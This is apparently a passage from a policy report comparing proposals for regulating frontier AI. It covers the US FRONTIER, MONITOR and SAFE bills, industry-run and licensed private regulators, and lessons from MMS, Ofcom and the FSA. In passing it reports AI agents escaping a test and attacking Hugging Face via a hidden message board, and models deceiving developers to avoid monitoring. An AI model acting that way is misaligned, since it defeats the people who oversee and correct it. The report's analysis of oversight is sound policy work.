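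Two later bills show how Congress's ideas shifted. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024) would have put a new office in the Commerce Department. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both sides of the chamber introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. Hawley and Blumenthal then returned with a proposal to gather evidence before choosing a regulator. Their bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a programme to test advanced AI and give Congress the data it needs for federal oversight.

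The Energy Department would run those tests and assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight. The options include licensing, a new agency and nationalisation.

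### How the July FRONTIER Act would have worked

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have written CAISI into law and had it license independent verification organisations. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

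A narrower bill, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would supervise developers in three tiers:

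- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They would publish a report on each new model by the time they released it, and report serious incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would publish a safety framework, register with the Under Secretary and hire an outside auditor every year.
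- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years. They would also have to engage a licensed independent verification organisation.

Registration resembles a licence because a large developer could not build or run a frontier model without it. But the developer would only have to file its ownership and contact details and pay a fee, and would not have to pass a safety test.

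The auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The verification organisation would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough for both internal use and release. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would then have a week to give its opinion of that response. A developer that failed to reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill itself would not require the developer to make the corrections, though later regulations might.

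Under the bill's definition of acceptable risk, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If a verification organisation expects a model to bring benefits worth $100 billion and estimates a 5% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if the benefits went mostly to the developer's customers and the damage fell on everyone else. The definition would at least give the regulator a threshold to enforce, which no American body has now, but nobody knows the probability of catastrophic damage that the organisation applying it would have to estimate.

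#### Incidents and emergency orders

The bill treats loss of control more directly than the California law does. Developers would have to report certain incidents within 72 hours, and these include "loss of control of such model" even if no one is hurt. The bill does not define the phrase, so a developer and the Under Secretary could disagree about whether an escape from a test environment counts. Developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

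The Commerce Secretary would have the power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

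The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 more to hold it and decide. If both took all the time allowed, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

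An order suspending a model would also cover later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer might evade the order by using a dangerous model to build a successor and arguing that the successor was a different product.

Two other clauses would have limited the government. One would have let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but never lower them. As training became more efficient, a developer could have built an equally capable model below the thresholds, and only Congress could have extended the law to cover it. The other clause would have made the emergency procedure the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have protected developers from arbitrary orders but also ruled out the informal pressure that the White House now uses.

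### The bills of December 2026

Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined this version. Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft came out about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

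Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three. The table adds the July bill. A dash means their comparison gives no detail on that point.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the regulator sits** | Commerce, under a new Under Secretary | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, with new powers for CAISI |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in three tiers | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
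| **Who tests** | Licensed verification organisations | Verification organisations | Verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Approval before release** | No | No | Yes | No licence, but models must meet federal standards |
| **Power to stop** | Emergency orders over development, release and internal use | Government can block dangerous models | Government can withhold approval | Government can block release and issue emergency orders to halt |
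| **Internal deployment** | Risk summaries, outside verification, emergency orders | — | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal deployment |
| **Loss of control** | A catastrophic risk and a reportable incident | — | — | Limits on the growth of capabilities; required human oversight |
| **State law** | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |
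| **Start date** | Federal rules after 180 days; most company duties after a year | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three December bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator would learn a good deal about developers and could block a dangerous model, but it would have fewer other rules to enforce.

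MONITOR would bring back the licensing idea of 2023 for advanced models only. Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that placing truly independent monitors within AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions, and that the law should require it of every company. His bill relies on verification organisations to do the testing. The practical advantage of licensing over an emergency power is that the developer must show that a model is safe enough before it leaves the laboratory, rather than officials having to show that it is dangerous before they can stop it. The weakness is that a model kept in the laboratory can still be deployed internally.

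SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and the only one that would have the government test models itself. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said developers of the most powerful systems should show they had "done their homework" before the systems are widely used. The draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. For example, CAISI might cap the yearly increase in a developer's training compute, or require a person to approve each experiment that AI agents propose. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

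No other federal bill had dealt directly with the danger that AI systems will build their successors faster than people can check them. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because officials can count chips more reliably than they can measure what a model can do. But a developer that found a more efficient training method could stay within its input limit while its models improved very quickly. CAISI would need both kinds of limit, and enough people inside the company to notice when capabilities were growing faster than inputs.

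SAFE's main fault is delay. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028. A developer could release a model and replace it in that time, at the pace that critics of an "FDA for AI" describe. The emergency power would fill part of the gap, but officials would need evidence to decide whether to halt a model, and the evaluators who would collect that evidence would not start work until the later measures took effect.

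### The Hugging Face attack under each bill

OpenAI would have been in the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act. It would probably have had 72 hours to report its models' escape from a test in July 2026 as a loss of control. The 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI recognised its own part in the attack so late that it might not have had to report anything until the attack was over. A verification organisation with continuing access to OpenAI's systems would have had a better chance of noticing the agents' message board, if it examined tests as well as safety policies.

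The Commerce Secretary would have had trouble justifying an emergency order on the damage alone, which was far below $1 billion. The Secretary could have argued that agents able to break into one company might next break into a hospital or a power grid, but whether that made a catastrophe "imminent" would have been open to dispute.

MONITOR's approval requirement would not have applied to the unreleased model, because OpenAI was not yet trying to release it. SAFE would require tests before internal deployment, but this attack took place during a test. Congress would need to say whether a developer's own evaluation counts as internal deployment. Given AISI's own incident, it would also need to say what precautions the government's evaluators must take during their evaluations. SAFE would, however, make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so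 Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI without proving that anyone intended the attack.

Anthropic's incident with a model below the frontier shows another gap in the July bill, which defines critical safety incidents only for frontier models. A developer in the top tier could lose control of a smaller model without having to report it.

### Designs that rely on existing agencies

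Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give the main role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), published on 7 October, proposes that NIST write enforceable federal standards with other agencies. The standards would cover loss of human control, automated improvement, agents that escape from secure test environments, cyberattacks, and weapons. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that the model met the standards.

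Few American proposals refer to the events of 2026 so precisely. Cantwell would also have NIST write separate standards for open-source models, which most frontier bills treat like any other model. But NIST has mostly written voluntary standards and has little experience of punishing companies that don't follow them. Congress would have to give enforcement powers to NIST or to another agency. Companies that now share problems freely with NIST might become more guarded if it became a regulator, as the Commons committee feared for AISI.

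*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would involve many more agencies. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which tell laboratories how to handle pathogens. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

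For example, the lowest level might cover models that could not get around any of the developer's controls in tests, and a higher level might cover models that sometimes could. A developer whose model moved up a level might have to cut off the model's internet access and have a person monitor it. Each developer now uses its own scale, but this one would cover every developer and would apply while a model was still in training.

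Sharing the work among agencies suits some hazards better than others. The health agencies have expertise in pathogens and the Energy Department in nuclear weapons, so each could lead on its own subject. No agency has comparable experience with AI systems that evade control, apart from the small group of testers at CAISI. As a result, the agencies might all sign the part of the scale that covers loss of control without any of them having really written it.

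The proposal also includes a team of independent federal examiners, who would work inside the leading companies with full access to buildings and models. It compares them to bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and the defence officials who work in weapons factories. This is the strongest right of access in any of the proposals, except perhaps SAFE's. But somebody would have to employ the examiners, settle their disagreements with developers and decide when a finding was serious enough to stop a training run, and the proposal does not spell out a power to stop one. A body that did those jobs would be a frontier regulator, even if other agencies wrote the rules it applied.

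### What the companies propose

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July 2026 for an industry-funded standards body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Under the plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

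Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, sets out five unsolved problems. Two of the three writers had been chief AI specialists at federal agencies.

The first concern is independence from the industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA's rules require governors who represent the public to outnumber those from the industry, but public governors can develop conflicts of interest too.

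National security would be a harder problem for an AI body than for FINRA, whose inspections have never produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If it became too secretive, it would turn into a branch of the intelligence services without their legal protections. But the United States might first learn of a model's dangerous ability from an adversary if the body avoided sensitive tests.

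Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that allies would accept standards from an American body funded by American companies, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs and privacy. The body would need guaranteed access to models, which testers now get one release at a time and at each company's discretion, and it would have to compete with those companies for staff. Finally, the science of measuring frontier models is not settled. Tests become too easy, results rarely come with a margin of error, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

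They would first separate three jobs. People with no industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and evaluators would be separate from both. That would deal with much of the first problem, but testing under Hassabis's plan would still start only as a release approached. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months, and under a 30-day rule outside testers might not have seen it until the last month.

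Other developers' proposals depend more on government. OpenAI's June blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory but would not let CAISI block a release, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, would let the government block a launch if a model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

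Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The July FRONTIER Act is open to a similar criticism, because it would also have replaced the government's informal influence with a single procedure and a high threshold.

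### What federal and state officials do now

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, so the federal government relies on pressure and agreements with developers, such as CAISI's. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models by federal agencies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A bill announced by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

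In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 4 December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The July FRONTIER Act would have given them a year. The Force has acted much faster than Congress could, but Congress has not yet set qualifications for these auditors, given them a right to see unreleased models, or decided who must act on the auditors' findings. If a developer ignored the deadline, the White House would have to rely on its other means of influence.

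Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as formalising the administration's current approach. That approach differs greatly from the White House's March framework, which opposed a new federal rule-making body. It also changes the choice before Congress, because the federal government no longer leaves the industry alone. Without a frontier regulator, officials may influence releases with no published criteria, hearings or right of appeal.

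California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. It also creates an office for frontier developers within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

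New York puts a small frontier regulator inside a sector regulator. The department knows little about training AI models, but unlike an emergency office, it is used to supervising whole companies, demanding records and keeping commercial secrets. New York shares California's narrow definition of an incident, so its shorter deadline might have made no difference to a case like the Hugging Face attack. None of the three states has a power to halt training like the one in the July FRONTIER Act.

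### Objections from opposite sides

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has generally opposed licensing for AI. Its scholars prefer to apply existing law to harms as they appear, and they worry that requiring advance permission would protect large companies from smaller rivals. The size tiers in the July bill partly address the worry about competition, because a start-up with little revenue would never need a verification organisation. The objection to advance permission itself remains, and it applies most strongly to MONITOR. The preference for acting after harm appears is also difficult to extend to loss of control, where the first serious harm might be irreversible.

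The Washington Examiner reported that some in the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing in the June draft. Safety groups attacked the draft for doing too little. LawAI argued that Congress should not pass it as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

That dispute centred on state law. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July bill, said he wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". A developer that must send three states different reports on the same incident has a reasonable complaint. But a state's right to go further matters more when the federal rules are weak or slow. Under the July bill, California could not have enforced new duties on audits or incident reports even if the federal definition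 of an incident had proved too narrow.

The federal proposals and state laws define reportable incidents differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm before an incident became reportable, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. The July bill put those cases back. If the June draft had passed, it would have been stronger than California's law on the first point and weaker on the second, and it would have prevented California from closing that gap for three years.

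The December bills come much closer to the safety groups' position, and none would override stronger state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits. Cantwell's framework would provide both. SAFE would set binding standards and have government evaluators do much of the auditors' work. MONITOR would require outside verification and approval, and the revised FRONTIER Act would require verification without binding standards.

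The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, as Romney's did. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. The bills will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

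## Would a new body be more expert, faster or easier to capture?

Sponsors of the American bills want officials, or private bodies that officials license, to judge frontier models, which few people know how to do. Some critics doubt that a public body could hire enough people with that skill. Others expect lobbyists to steer a new regulator, or worry that nobody would be left to correct its mistakes.

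### Hiring people who can test a model

One argument for a single team is that it would pool specialists. If 13 British regulators each hired three people who could evaluate a frontier model, they would employ 39 specialists, but no regulator could run a large evaluation alone. One team of 39 could cover computer security, biology and the behaviour of agents. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a similar waste among international organisations, which must each pay for their own machine learning experts.

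Whether a new body could recruit those 39 people depends more on its pay rules than on its remit. The Competition and Markets Authority follows civil service pay rules because it is a government department, while the FCA is a company and sets its own salaries. AISI's staff are civil servants, but in 2025 it advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, more than half of which was a special allowance on top of a normal salary. Ministers could let existing regulators pay the same allowance, and a new regulator without one would probably struggle to recruit such staff.

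Dean Ball, a prominent opponent of a central government regulator, worries more about government bodies' money and equipment than about their hiring. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks fixed pay scales and slow recruitment may hold governments back, but he notes that the British and American AI safety institutes have by most accounts hired well. His example of inadequate resources is the bureau in the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported its work, yet it had outdated computer systems and too little money, and in early 2025 it faced a possible cut. Most existing regulators could have the same problems, so this is a better argument for a levy on industry than for any particular design.

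Regulators could also share testers without merging. AISI could examine a model once and report the results to every regulator that oversees companies using it. The regulators would need a right to request tests, and AISI would need legal permission to pass on developers' secrets and a rule for deciding which requests to handle first. Each regulator would still need a few people who understood the results. For example, if AISI found that a model ignored an instruction to stop in two of 1,000 trials, the FCA would have to decide whether banks could let that model move money.

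### A chokepoint for lobbyists

Regulatory capture often happens without corruption. Officials who need a company's help to understand its technology tend to defer to it, and frontier AI is very hard to understand. Ball argues that lobbying by groups outside the AI industry is a concern too. Schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies may all lose business to AI, and they include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. He thinks a central regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" where any of them could seek rules that slowed AI down or made it less useful.

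Lawyers, for example, might persuade the regulator that a licensed lawyer must review every legal answer a model gives. That rule would affect every legal product built on a model, including those for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Ball considers such conflicts political and wants legislators to settle them openly. He fears that legislators would instead pass the decision to officials at a central regulator and present it as a technical one.

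The lawyers could, however, make the same request to the existing legal regulators, who might well be more receptive. Ball's argument therefore counts against sector regulators too, although a captured sector regulator can do damage only in its own field. The argument also depends on the central body's remit. All these groups would have a reason to lobby an AI-wide regulator that made rules for medicine, schools and courts. A frontier regulator whose statute covered only catastrophic harm could not grant the lawyers' request, though legislators might widen its remit later. The EU's AI Office has a broad remit and already faces competing demands on its 36 evaluators.

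### Private regulators under licence

Ball wants oversight of frontier developers and co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on regulating them as companies, but he objects to giving government a monopoly on that oversight. He proposes instead that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose one or opt out. The chosen body would audit the developer every year, and its certificate would protect the developer from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing a model. If a criminal used the model to defraud pensioners, for example, the victims could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

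A developer might pick the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that the body had certified would then lose its protection. This would give a careful developer a reason not to share a certifier with a careless one. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. It might also be hard to use, because if most of the industry relied on one body, the commission would have to expose all those companies to lawsuits to punish a single failure.

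The scheme gives developers little extra reason to prevent a loss of control. Ball deliberately leaves them liable for their own use of models, including when a model escapes from a secure environment and harms outsiders, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI against a claim from Hugging Face. This limit is sensible, but it means the legal protection developers gain by joining does not cover internal deployment. The private bodies could still examine internal models, because Ball wants them to oversee the whole company. If they found a dangerous model, they could withdraw the certificate but not stop the training run.

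In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that government set an outcome, license private regulators that can show they achieve it, and require each company to hire one. The private regulators would set requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. They would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on safety, because a regulator that missed the outcome could lose its licence. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire a regulator.

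Hadfield and Clark mainly want to attract private investment into better methods of oversight, which they think governments are bad at inventing. AISI is a partial counterexample, since it wrote Inspect, a free program that other organisations also use to test models.

Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models is biological weapons. An expert panel would license testing firms whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The panel would start with that general standard and could add specific measurements as the science improved. A similar standard for loss of control would be harder to enforce. Officials can judge a private regulator of self-driving cars partly by counting crashes, but they can't wait for frontier models to escape permanently before deciding whether a regulator is doing its job.

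The market for private regulators would also be very small. Hadfield and Clark say government would save resources by supervising five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but the United States has only about five to ten frontier developers. If eight developers shared four private regulators equally, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark accept that a field with only two or three companies could hardly sustain competing regulators. The verification organisations in the July FRONTIER Act would have the same difficulty, because only developers in the top tier would have to hire one.

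Much would depend on how government paid the private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such a market, warns against paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour. If regulators made an effort, companies would learn to behave well, so the regulators would catch nobody, earn nothing and have little reason to invest in better tests. The model favours paying regulators by default and withholding payment if they miss something they should have found. It assumes that the government can make every company use a regulator.

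Hadfield and Clark also describe two failures of private oversight. The credit rating agencies that misjudged securities before the 2008 financial crisis were shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check the work properly before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), an earlier version of the proposal, gives two cases that are more hopeful, the private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of legal services in the UK. But those fields have far more companies than frontier AI, so a regulator there can afford to lose a client.

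### How the drilling industry influenced its regulator

Public regulators that oversee a single sector can also end up serving the industry they supervise. The Minerals Management Service, which the US Interior Department created in 1982, leased out the seabed for oil and gas, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in American waters.

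President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that conflicting purposes, political and industry pressure, a growing shortage of expertise and a severe lack of money had weakened federal regulation for years. Because of industry opposition, the Minerals Management Service did not require companies to have a documented safety management system until September 2010, five months after the explosion. Industry objections also helped defeat a plan to collect more data on incidents, so companies had no legal duty to report near misses. California's law on frontier AI does not require such reports either.

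In May 2010 the Interior Department announced that it would break up MMS. According to *Regulatory Reforms*, three agencies replaced it on 1 October 2011, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that the commission called an early stage of the reorganisation a "significant improvement" but thought it left deeper problems. Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts* (2010) reported that the commission's co-chair, William Reilly, also questioned whether the conflict of interest would disappear while the Interior Department still both collected revenue and enforced safety. These doubts seem to have been justified. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* found that the formal division had little effect on how the staff responsible for the three missions worked together.

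Reorganising MMS would not have solved all its problems. Hogue (2010), in *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*, distinguishes employees' personal conflicts of interest, which ethics rules can address, from conflicts between an agency's missions. An AI regulator could require an employee who owned shares in a developer to sell them, but the sale would not resolve a conflict between missions if ministers had also told the regulator to help the country's AI industry grow.

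On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, merged the leasing and safety agencies again. The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps revenue collection separate and cites duplicated managers and computer systems. According to the order, reviews of the 2010 disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures, not the organisation of MMS. This is only partly fair, because the commission criticised the companies but also documented serious weaknesses in federal regulation. Former investigators warned that the merger could harm safety oversight (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate the plan (Jared Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

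The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the US government owns the seabed and earns money from each lease but collects no royalties on AI models. But governments want AI companies to bring them growth and military strength, which gives them a similar reason to be lenient on safety. The main American bills would create a similar conflict in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, and the EU's AI Office already has such a conflict. Legislators could separate promotion from regulation by statute, so that no minister could recombine them by order.

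The commission also wanted oil and gas companies to pay for their regulators through compulsory fees, partly so that Congress would have less reason to cut the agencies' budgets. Industry money is less dangerous as a compulsory fee than in a regulatory market, because a company that must pay a fixed fee to one regulator cannot switch to another. The FINRA-style body proposed for AI would also have no rival, but companies might influence it through seats on its board.

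### How long a new body takes

Cihon and colleagues argue that central institutions are slow to create and may adapt badly afterwards. They were writing about international bodies, and their evidence comes mostly from treaties. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force.

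A national legislature can move faster because it does not need 125 governments to agree, but it can still take years. British ministers proposed Ofcom in December 2000, and it took over its powers on 29 December 2003. The Interior Department broke up MMS in about half that time, without waiting for a new statute. AISI started even faster, but it had no regulatory powers. Legislation usually takes the most time, and sector regulators would also need it before they could inspect unreleased models. They are therefore faster only at what they can already do, such as restricting a bank's use of an agent.

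A central body's stability can become a weakness. Cihon and colleagues fear that an institution designed around today's problems "might break before it bends". This could happen to a frontier regulator if its statute defined frontier models by a fixed amount of training compute and developers found ways to get dangerous abilities with less. Legislators could reduce the risk with a sunset clause, under which the definition would expire after, say, five years unless they renewed it. They could also write the statute around general principles and let the regulator fill in the details. Cihon and colleagues still think a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but a badly designed one could be worse and might discredit later attempts at centralisation.

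Some of their concerns apply less to a national regulator. An international body may have to weaken its rules to attract many members, but a national regulator does not have to persuade the companies on its territory to join. Britain would still face a milder version of this problem, because most frontier developers are based abroad and could keep a model off the British market if they disliked the rules.

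### Two British mergers

Ofcom is the more encouraging case. It combined five regulators of telecommunications, broadcasting, radio and spectrum, because the technologies were converging (people could watch television on a mobile phone) and the old bodies did not always cooperate effectively. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) found that the merged regulator cost less to run than its predecessors and was meeting many of the merger's aims. But the merger cost at least £80 million, and the government's assessment had estimated only the preparatory costs, at £5 million. The government had also set no measurable objectives, so the auditors could not easily say whether the merger was worth the money.

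In 2010 the National Audit Office still could not tell whether Ofcom was meeting its objectives, because Ofcom did not publish how it measured its own success. The auditors did find healthy competition in communications, and credited regulation with some of it because Ofcom had made BT open its network to other companies. Ofcom was spending about £122 million a year, 27% less than the five old regulators, according to The Register's *Ofcom fails comms test* (2010).

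General-purpose models also bring together fields that used to be separate, which supports pooling expertise as Ofcom did. But Ofcom inherited experienced staff, working procedures and legal powers from its predecessors. Britain has no frontier AI regulator for a new body to absorb, so the new body would have set-up costs without the savings from a merger. Ministers should decide in advance how they would judge its performance. They could record how many weeks before release outside testers now see a model, and check after two years whether testers were getting access earlier.

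The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had a worse record. The government announced it in 1997 as a single supervisor for banks, insurers and investment firms, and it gained its full powers in December 2001. It had to make sure that banks were sound and treated their customers fairly. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, and a year later the government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland.

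The FSA's internal review of Northern Rock, published in March 2008, criticised how the FSA had supervised the bank and how its managers had overseen that work. The FSA's December 2011 report on the Royal Bank of Scotland found that before the crisis the FSA's leaders had paid far more attention to the treatment of customers than to the soundness of banks. On 1 April 2013 a new Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the soundness of banks, and the FCA took over supervising their conduct.

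The merger was only part of the explanation. The 2011 report also described political pressure for light regulation, and banks failed in the United States too, which had several bank regulators. But an AI-wide regulator could easily have the same problem with attention as the FSA. Its staff would receive complaints every day about refused loans and stopped benefits, and perhaps none about a model in a developer's laboratory. A separate frontier regulator would avoid this competition for attention. A protected budget for work on loss of control would help an AI-wide regulator, as it would help the AI Office. Parliament could also give the regulator a separate statutory objective for that work.

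### When a second regulator helps

If one regulator is responsible for everything, its mistakes may go uncorrected. Cihon and colleagues point out that a system of many institutions fails completely only if all of them fail at once. The same reasoning supports Camacho and Glicksman's case for overlap in bank supervision.

Suppose two regulators examine every frontier model and each misses 20 of every 100 dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about four of the same faults. But if both rely on AISI's tests, and those tests miss 15 of the 100, both regulators will miss at least those 15, however carefully they read the results. Sharing one testing body therefore requires fewer experts but loses much of the protection that a second regulator provides. A government could keep some of that protection by having another laboratory test the riskiest models with different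 methods.

Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that damaged ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and countries took almost thirty years to amend the treaty. Two AI regulators could make a similar mistake. A privacy regulator might tell a developer to quickly delete logs that the frontier regulator needed to find out how a model had escaped. Companies can also use overlap as an argument against regulation. When the drilling industry fought the plan to collect more data on incidents, it argued, among other things, that the plan might duplicate what companies already reported to the Coast Guard.

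A second regulator also causes more false alarms. If each regulator wrongly objects to five of every 100 safe models, independently of the other, and either can block a release, together they will block almost ten. The delay would probably not be worthwhile for a routine update that a developer could withdraw within minutes. It would be easier to justify before a developer published a model's weights, because nobody can undo their publication.
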